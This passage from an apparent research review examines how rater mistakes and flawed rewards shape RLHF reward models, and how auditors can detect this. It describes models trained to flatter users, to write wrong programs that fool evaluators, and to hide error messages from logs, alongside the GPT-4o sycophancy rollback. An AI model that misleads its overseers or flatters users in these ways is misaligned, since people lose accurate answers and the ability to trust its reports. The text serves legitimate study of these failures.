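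Optimisation did not always increase sycophancy. Using the same reward model to choose among up to 32 samples from an ordinary model made the chosen response less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback on work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistakes about who wrote a poem. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

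Sycophancy can also arise without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, whose instructions either emphasised a value such as supportiveness or played it down. Agreement that the facts did not justify was more common when the instructions emphasised the value (39.9% against 36.9%). They had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. In another experiment, without training, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised unjustified agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a system's sycophancy came from its raters.

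### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

An absorbed error may also make a system's mistakes harder for people to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems. They gave 35 people experienced in reading tasks three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). They gave 10 students experienced in programming ten minutes to judge each program and let them run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

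Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading questions, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they built a reward by hand. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly tried a few simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward predicted evaluators' verdicts better than true correctness did.

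| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the systems were correct, but evaluators approved their answers more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The first column of figures covers only problems that the system got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers cannot explain the increase in approval. Reduced effort cannot explain it either, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Those programs were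 harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing others.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a correct reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The training procedure could therefore teach the task, so the flawed rewards must have caused the original result. The contrast is less clear for reading, because the correct reward gave no credit for good explanations. The resulting explanations were unconvincing and left many evaluators unsure.

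We also cannot tell from the contrast whether the flaws in the rewards came from human errors or from the reward model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the result to bugs in the training setup. They report that the reward models for the reading task did not receive the passage, so they could assess only whether an argument sounded plausible. The system being trained received only the start of each passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly but could still learn to be persuasive.

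In a rerun of the training with the general reward, a newer language model and full passages for both the system and the reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn the task, but other changes also mattered. The rerun did not include the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the repaired system's remaining wrong answers would also have become more convincing.

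In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that shortened inputs are common in practice. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long text. The reading experiment therefore tests what happens when facts cannot be checked during supervision. It is weak evidence that a reward model given proper information would learn its raters' errors.

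The programming experiment is better evidence of the effect of a human limitation. Its reward copied a known habit of evaluators, and the trained model wrote programs that exploited that habit in new evaluations. The training setup also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues wrote the limitation into the reward by hand, so the experiment shows how such a reward affects a system, but not whether a reward model would have learned the limitation from ratings.

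### Raters who see only part of what happened

Unbiased raters can also mislead a reward model if they cannot see everything a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever outcome seems better given that belief. The reward learner treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything.

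Suppose a system installs software and the rater sees only its log. A successful installation is worth 10 units and a failed one is worth nothing. The rater knows that an error message means failure and believes a log without errors means success 90% of the time, so the rater values a log without errors at 9 units. If half of all installations fail, a system that reports its errors appears to earn 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 units on average. A system that hides error messages always produces a log without errors, so it appears to earn 9. Both actually earn 5 on average, but training on the rater's judgements favours the system that hides errors.

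Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a system gives up some real value to make its good work more visible, for example by spending time on a detailed log that the user does not need. They prove that if the best policy by the rater's judgements is worse than the truly best policy, it must show at least one of these faults relative to the truly best policy.

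These proofs assume that the learner has unlimited data and is wrong only about what the rater saw, so any fault in the learned reward comes from that error. They do not show how real raters behave. A rater who grew suspicious of clean logs, for example, would lower their estimate or ask to see more. If the learner knows what the rater saw and what they would conclude from it, it can sometimes recover the true reward. In other cases several rewards fit the judgements equally well, as they did for the commuter whose beliefs were unknown.

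### OpenAI's 2025 rollback

A similar problem appeared in a deployed system in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

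The covariance theorem suggests how a modest change could do this. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing with a false belief 0.2 lower than correcting it, while the reward from clicks scores agreeing 0.8 higher. If clicks make up 10% of the combined reward, agreeing scores 0.1 lower overall and training suppresses it. If they make up 30%, agreeing scores 0.1 higher and training amplifies it. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

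OpenAI's evidence that the problem came from people is its own diagnosis. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and published no comparison that removed only the clicks. OpenAI noted that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, which fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding about user profiles. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about Wen's experiment, but they accept that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from training on hired raters' judgements.

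It is also unclear how many of the clicks were mistakes. A user who clicks thumbs-up on flattery may have enjoyed it, and may or may not still endorse that preference later. The click is easier to call an error when the answer confirmed a false belief, because most people who ask a factual question want the truth.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead. The trial was not an independent check, because users who reward agreeable answers with clicks are likely to favour them in a trial too.

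## Testing the raters and their labels

To find out whether raters make a particular mistake, an auditor needs evidence that can contradict them. OpenAI's user trial could not provide it. The tests below need only the raters and their labels, not access to the reward model. Each test misses some mistakes, and several cannot detect a rater who is consistently wrong.

| Test | What it can expose | What it misses |
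|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again later | Slips, guesses and preferences made up on the spot | Any bias the rater has both times |
| Reword the question or swap the order of the answers | Reactions to wording or position | Biases that do not depend on either |
| Include items with known answers | Carelessness and shared misconceptions | Errors on questions nobody can check |
| Have experts relabel the items | Errors due to lack of knowledge | Errors the experts share |
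| Give raters more time | Errors due to haste | Misconceptions that survive reflection |
| Give raters help from an AI | Details they overlooked | The AI's own errors |

### Asking the same question again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of the pairs. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first rated one answer much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better. The 58.6% comes from only 29 pairs, so its 95% interval runs from about 41% to 77%, and agreement on slight preferences may have been little better than chance.

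If a rater picks a given answer with probability p each time, the chance of making the same choice twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Ignoring ties, 68% agreement corresponds to p = 0.8. The original commuter, who takes the slow road on 80% of days, would therefore score 68% on a repeat test, as would someone who takes it equally often for the view. The test measures how noisy the choices are, but not whether the consistent part of them reflects a preference or a mistake. The researchers discarded inconsistent comparisons before testing their reward model, which removes many slips but keeps the consistent biases.

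### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Some raters are unsteady because they have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply decades of survey research to this problem. They cite a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers the same people gave at another time. Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' responses on a range from no information about values to a great deal:

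- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to answer anyway.
- A constructed preference is one the rater puts together on the spot, from whatever considerations stand out. It carries some information but may change with the context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater misreading it.
- A genuine preference stays the same over time and under rewording, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do.

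An auditor can test a rater's consistency by repeating an item, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or comparing the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. None of these checks detects raters who understand the question differently from one another. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent. To find such differences, the auditor has to interview raters or compare statistically how different groups use the scale.

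Ghafouri and colleagues tried some of these checks on existing data. In PRISM, an international collection of chatbot ratings, they found 44 cases in which one person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only conflicting ratings, these proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are. The line between the first two categories also depends on content, with conflicting scores counted as a non-attitude for a greeting but as a constructed preference for an exchange about a celebrity's merits as a role model.

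*PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI is, includes three pairs of requests that mean the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the reworded version.

Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests. The less consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, although the abstract gives 13 points as the effect of filtering. A learner that weighted all raters equally would therefore infer a more lenient standard than the consistent raters hold.

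The consistent raters are not necessarily right. Someone who gives every request a score of 100 is perfectly consistent. Scores near the top of a scale also have less room to vary, so strict raters may seem steadier than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also consider whether inattention explains the results, but point out that raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

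### When disagreement reflects values

Many researchers think it is a mistake to treat disagreement between raters as error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording, differences in interpretation or differences in values, and that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. *PluriHarms* takes a similar view. If this view is right, an auditor who removes dissenting raters may be deleting evidence of what people want.

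Repeated questions can separate unsteady raters from raters who steadily disagree. Let each rater choose answer A with their own probability p, and assume that repeated choices are independent. Then

$$\Pr(\text{a rater agrees with themselves}) - \Pr(\text{two raters agree}) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where the variance is taken across raters. If half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, a rater repeats their own choice 82% of the time, but two raters picked at random agree only 50% of the time. The 32-point difference shows that the raters hold different views. If they were all guessing, both figures would be 50%.

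This comparison cannot detect a mistake that all raters share, because the difference would also be zero if every rater chose A 90% of the time, whether or not A was the better answer. It also does not explain why raters differ. To investigate that, an auditor can give both groups the same facts and ask again. If the groups now agree, their disagreement was probably about the facts, but if they still disagree, it may be about values or what the question means.

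### Raters who do not recognise their own choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some comparisons, they saw their selected answer on a new page and were asked to justify it. Four times per rater, Wu instead showed the rejected answer and told the rater they had selected it. Raters did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases.

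In 21% of the swaps, raters gave reasons that came from the answer they had rejected. Asking raters to explain their choices is therefore a weak check, because a fluent explanation may have nothing to do with the choice.

The study does not show that the original choices were wrong, since raters made them before the swap, with both answers in view. In another 34.5% of the swaps, raters gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they apparently remembered something about it. A person can choose well and later forget the details or trust what the page shows. Such swaps would not affect the labels in ordinary rating work, because the platform records each choice when the rater makes it.

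In a separate experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons and trained two small reward models on the altered data to measure the effect of wrong labels. One model's reward margin, the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers, halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the other's halved at about 33%. But reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranked as the raters had, by only 0.9 percentage points.

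Accuracy barely moved because random reversals, like slips, shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, and accuracy depends only on that order. If 90% of raters prefer one answer, reversing a random 19% of labels halves the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores, from 2.2 to 1.1. The preferred answer still scores higher until half the labels are wrong.

Errors concentrated on close comparisons did much more damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, little of the reward signal remained, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Real raters probably make the most errors on close pairs. Reversing half of all labels at random removed any information about preferences, including any preference for length. The smaller model still tended to score longer answers higher, so this shortcut came from the learner rather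 than the labels.

An auditor would have even less warning than these figures suggest. Wu measured accuracy on test labels that nobody had reversed, but an auditor's test labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels.

### Choosing an independent standard

To show that a consistent judgement is wrong, an auditor needs an independent standard, which they can create by planting errors. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one of the two long answers in each pair. Raters called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the answer without planted errors in 76.83% of the rest.

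This method can also test whether raters miss more mistakes in confident answers than in cautious ones. The auditor plants errors in the more confident answer in half the pairs and in the more cautious answer in the other half, then compares how often raters catch them. As with known-goal tasks for demonstrators, the auditor should first check that raters understand what they are judging.

Companies often use items with known answers, or golden questions, to identify careless raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) found that golden questions distinguished good raters better when they looked like ordinary items than when they were labelled as attention checks. It judged raters by their agreement with earlier raters, on items where a reward model gave the earlier raters a more than 90% probability of being right. Such a test can catch carelessness,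 but it would penalise a rater who avoided a mistake that the earlier raters and the reward model shared.

Standards other than known answers make mistakes of their own. Suppose raters are wrong about 30% of a set of two-option items. A standard that repeats half of those mistakes, and is wrong on 10% of the items the raters got right, disagrees with the raters on

$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 22\%$$

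of the items. An auditor who counted every disagreement as a rater's error would be wrong about nearly a third of them, and would also miss half of the raters' real errors.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with experts on a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups gave different labels to 23.6% and picked opposite winners in 9.2%. These reversals are good places to look for errors that crowdworkers share. But across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so one expert's label is a poor standard.

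The groups ranked the six chatbots in the data the same way because their differences largely cancelled out. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so the choice of labelers can still affect it even when the ranking is stable.

Expert judgement is more useful in some fields than in others. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing research reports disagreed on about 29% of the pairs, and agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. Professional training can also introduce standards that users do not share. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental-health experts to different frameworks and norms. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of the conversations where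 experts judged a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. The crowdworkers may have missed something, or the experts may have been applying a professional norm. Asking the people who received such replies would help determine which.

In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judging whether content was true were right 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds and 67.3% of the time when they were faster. But they set their own pace, so the slower judgements may have come from more careful people. An auditor can test the effect of haste by assigning time limits at random. Extra time may not be enough for raters to catch persuasive errors, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs that misled them more often.

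**Help from an AI.** In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on items with reliable answers. Some raters worked alone. Others chose from up to three answers that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet suggested, or worked through a question that Google's Gemini had divided into parts, many of them already filled in. Each figure below is the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

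| | Sonnet: without help | Sonnet: with help | Gemini: without help | Gemini: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items that the AI got wrong by itself | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Raters who had an AI's help were about as accurate overall as those who didn't, but they corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused this difference. Even so, an auditor should not treat judgements made with an AI's help as independent of that AI.

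Replacing the raters with an AI has similar problems. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's errors correlated more closely with Gemini's (0.60) than people's errors did with either model's (0.41). Since a reward model is usually a language model too, unaided people may be a more independent check on it even when they are no more accurate. Jha tested three language models as judges. All three agreed with the crowdworkers about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts, and they reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

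### Giving less weight to labels that look biased

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Horter, Markham and colleagues, uses a language model to correct the labels' influence during training. The language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then gives that comparison its own rationality parameter,

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

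where θ sets how likely bias must be before the comparison loses much of its influence, and k sets how sharply the influence falls. The estimate depends on the answer the rater chose. A rater who gives the sound answer to a question that misleads most people therefore keeps a high β.

Consider a pair in which three raters choose the biased answer for every one who chooses the sound answer. Let g be the reward of the sound answer minus that of the biased one, and let β_b and β_s be the parameters for the biased and sound choices. The learner minimises

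$$L(g) = -3 \ln \sigma(-\beta_b\, g) - \ln \sigma(\beta_s\, g)$$

This curve has a single lowest point. At g = 0 its slope is (3β_b − β_s)/2, and the lowest point lies at a positive g only if that slope is negative. The sound answer therefore gets the higher reward only when

$$\beta_b < \frac{\beta_s}{3}$$

When β_s is 1, the inferred gap is −1.10 for β_b = 1, −0.58 for β_b = 0.5, and 0.74 for β_b = 0.2. The threshold is the same if the learner instead multiplies each comparison's loss by that comparison's β. Using a single β for all comparisons can never satisfy the condition, so changing β did not help with the commuter.

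The language model must also identify the biased answer often enough to leave sound labels in the majority. Suppose biased labels outnumber sound ones three to one, the language model is right about a fraction *p* of the pairs, and the learner ignores every choice the language model considers biased. For each original sound label, *p* sound labels and 3(1 − *p*) biased ones remain, so sound labels are in the majority only if *p* is above 75%. If the ratio is five to one, *p* must be above 83%.

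Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases, such as anchoring. They paired a correct answer with a biased one and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A language model answered 42.4% of the questions in the larger dataset correctly before this training, 1.8% after training with a fixed β of 1, and 67.6% after training with the correction. When biased labels outnumbered sound ones five to one, the model trained with the correction answered 53.5% correctly.

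The language model that judged bias in this dataset classified 82.2% of pairs correctly, and the benefit of the correction depended heavily on the model's accuracy. For the 21 biases it identified more than 85% of the time, the correction raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 points. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's estimates and concluded that the correction does more good than harm even when the judge is right only 57% of the time. They based this on the size of the changes in β, without retraining the model, and their measure does not account for the biased labels' three-to-one majority. By the calculation above, biased labels would still outweigh correct ones on a typical pair at 57% accuracy.

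No human raters took part, so the experiment does not show how well the method would handle real ratings, where nobody knows which labels are biased. The researchers also relied on known answers, using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically backwards and choosing k and θ with labelled data. A judge that can tell which answer is biased supplies the independent standard itself, and could have labelled the pairs without the raters. If it shares the raters' bias, it will leave their labels at full weight. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a machine overrules what people said they preferred. The risk is greater for matters of taste than for errors in probability, where most people would accept the correction.

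### Raters' working conditions and training

A rater's bias may also depend on their state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for the effects of stress and suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a comforting answer, the overall preference for comforting answers rises by 3 points. Starting from an even split, this shift would add ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 units, to the learned reward for comfort. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove it.

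A repeat test would miss bias from stress if raters were under the same strain both times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that looks for preferences that drift during a working session or as raters see more distressing material. It needs timestamps and, for some tests, rater identities. The audit is so far only a proposal, and they have no direct evidence that stress changes preference labels. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation.

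Developers can try to make the raters behave as the learner assumes, instead of adapting the learner to the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Reward learners often assume that raters compare the total reward collected in each clip. Another model assumes that raters compare how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best possible ones. The two models evaluate a clip differently if it stops just before the vehicle reaches its goal, because the clip may contain perfect decisions but little reward.

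Showing raters either the total reward or the quality of decisions beside the clips made their choices fit the corresponding model better, but this requires knowing the true reward. Training raters to calculate one of these quantities also worked when they rated clips from the same game. In a new game, training still had an effect for total reward but not for the quality of decisions, perhaps because the latter is harder to calculate and tired the raters. Rewording the question helped only in some settings.

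Training raters this way can reduce misspecification, but it also makes a good fit less informative, because the raters have learned to give the answers the model predicts. A better fit also doesn't guarantee a better reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained raters to compare total reward, and their choices followed total reward more closely than those of untrained raters, but the rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly.

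## Testing the learned reward itself

A reward model is in some ways easier to test than a person. An auditor can score thousands of answers, change one sentence in each and score them again, without fatigue or memory of the earlier version affecting the results. But nobody has the true reward to compare the model with, which rules out distance measures such as STARC. The auditor has to show that the scores respond to something people do not want, and then find out whether the raters or the learner caused it. Accuracy on the raters' labels can't show either, because it can stay high when many labels are wrong.

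### Counterfactual pairs

Long answers may get higher scores because a reward model favours length, or because they contain more useful information. To tell these apart, an auditor can use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery, by which they mean agreeing with users and echoing their views. They made each pair in three steps:

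1. GPT-4o answered a question.
2. It rewrote the answer to increase the feature, for example by making the answer longer and changing nothing else.
3. It rewrote the new version to take the feature out again.

The test compares the two rewritten versions with each other and doesn't use the original. When a language model rewrites an answer, it also tends to change other things, such as the phrasing, and a reward model may respond to those changes. Much of this effect cancels out because both versions have been rewritten.

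Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because those questions were about research on language processing.

For pair i, let m be 1 if the reward model gives the version with more of the feature a higher score, and 0 otherwise. Let h be 1 if most raters prefer that version, and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

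$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the reward model favours the feature, and the auditor can compare it with how often people do. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree.

Four public reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They favoured jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually favoured them too, and the models disagreed with people on only about 13% of those pairs.

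The reward models' preference for jargon may have come from their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons behind these models. When only one answer contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. But people who saw pairs that differed mainly in jargon usually chose the plainer version. The answers with jargon in the training data were probably better in some other way, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon as a shortcut.

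Some pairs differed in more than one feature. In a published example for vagueness, the specific answer is in prose and the vague one is a series of labelled headings, so a reward model that favours lists might score the vague answer higher because of its format. In a published example for length, the longer answer also adds technical terms. An auditor can reduce this problem by measuring the other features in each pair and dropping pairs that differ in several. Skew also ignores the size of the difference in score, which determines how far training will change a system's behaviour, so the auditor should report the average difference as well.

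Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They took training comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the result. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a standard benchmark hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from two features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval |
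|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The method trains a reward model to score a feature lower. This was the right correction for vagueness and jargon, which the reward models scored more highly than human raters did. The models had not overrated lists or flattery relative to the raters, so for those features the extra training either had no effect or moved the models' scores further from the raters'.

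### Adding an independent standard

People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar or slightly lower rate. A reward model that had absorbed the raters' weakness for flattery would give the same result, so a test that treats raters as the standard would not detect this flaw.

The reward models and the raters disagreed on 40.6% of individual flattery pairs, but this is weak evidence that the models had not copied the raters, because the raters hardly agreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by giving a unanimous vote 1 point and a two-to-one vote two-thirds of a point. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure, and the raters scored 74.1% on flattery. The majority's choice on any one pair may therefore have been close to chance, in which case even a perfect copy of the raters could not have predicted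 it reliably.

To detect an error that a reward model shares with its raters, an auditor needs to compare both with an independent standard. Suppose the auditor collects 100 questions in which a user states a false belief. For each question, the auditor writes two answers matched for length and tone, one agreeing with the belief and one correcting it. The independent standard always favours the correction. The table gives invented results for two reward models, each compared with the raters who trained it.

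| Who prefers the false answer | Pairs for reward model A | Pairs for reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the reward model nor its raters | 48 | 54 |
| Only the raters | 10 | 4 |
| Only the reward model | 12 | 36 |
| Both | 30 | 6 |

Both reward models score the false answer higher in 42 of the 100 pairs, so a test against known answers alone cannot distinguish them. Reward model A repeats 30 of its raters' 40 mistakes, a copying rate of 75%, but errs on only 12 of the 60 pairs they judged correctly. Since its mistakes are mostly theirs, it has probably absorbed their error. Reward model B makes most of its mistakes on pairs the raters judged correctly, which suggests that it learned a shortcut of its own.

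With 100 pairs, the 42% error rate has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. Halving that margin would take 400 pairs. A's copying rate is based on only 40 pairs, so its margin is wider, at about 13 points. The 20% error rate on the other 60 pairs has a margin of about 10 points. The 55-point gap between these two rates is still much too large to be due to chance.

Even if the copying rate is high, the labels may not have caused the mistakes, so the auditor should still compare A with an identical reward model trained on correct labels. The auditor should also include pairs in which the user's belief is true. A reward model that favours an answer only when it agrees with the user, whether or not the user is right, is responding to the user's opinion. One that is wrong equally often when the user's belief is true and when it is false may just be bad at the subject.

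### Biases in strong reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Four were at or near the top of a public ranking at the time, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small network.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The older model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models were less likely to choose it when it was wordy, so they more often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of these models had selected training data to remove a preference for length. Fein and colleagues think this went too far, which would mean that an attempt to fix one fault in the reward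 model introduced another.

They tested the treatment of doubt by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. If C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U the expression of doubt, a good reward r should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

All five reward models broke the last part of this rule, because they scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment similarly overestimated the errors in cautious answers, so it is plausible that the reward models absorbed this mistake from people. But those crowdworkers did not train these reward models. Fein and colleagues had known answers but collected no judgements from raters, and Bharadwaj and colleagues had no known answers to compare with their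 raters' judgements, so neither experiment allows the full three-way comparison.

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion from the user. They then added a suggestion and measured how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
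|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model fits the usual picture of sycophancy, since it almost always scores agreement higher when the user is right and usually does so when the user is wrong. The DeBERTa model does not fit, because it ranked the answers to all of these questions correctly without a suggestion, and a correct suggestion lowered its accuracy to 60%. Any mention of an answer seems to have disrupted its scoring, so its 63% is poor evidence that it rewards agreement. The three Skywork models had the same training process but different underlying language models, so raters cannot explain why their rates for wrong suggestions ranged from 24% to 43%.

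Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour answers in certain positions. The models' scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's style. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles.

They could remove several of these biases without retraining. Let **h** be the list of numbers inside the reward model from which it computes a score. Averaging **h** over hedged answers, subtracting the average over direct answers and rescaling to length 1 gives a direction **p** that represents hedging. The correction removes that direction:

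$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The correction reduced the biases about length and doubt, and in some of the models it also reduced the bias about position. Average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark was 70.1% before correction and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards. Because accuracy barely changed when the biases were reduced, the benchmark is not a good test for them.

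The method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. It can also remove useful information. In a test of whether reward models preferred labels such as "confidence: high" on correct answers, fully removing the confidence directions raised one model's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered another's from 0.35 to 0.13. How easily the method corrects a bias does not show whether the bias came from raters.

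### What reward models memorise

A reward model may also treat comparisons it has seen differently from new ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this with two collections of human comparisons, PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each collection, so that every pair was in the training data 20 times and left out five times. The memorisation of a pair is

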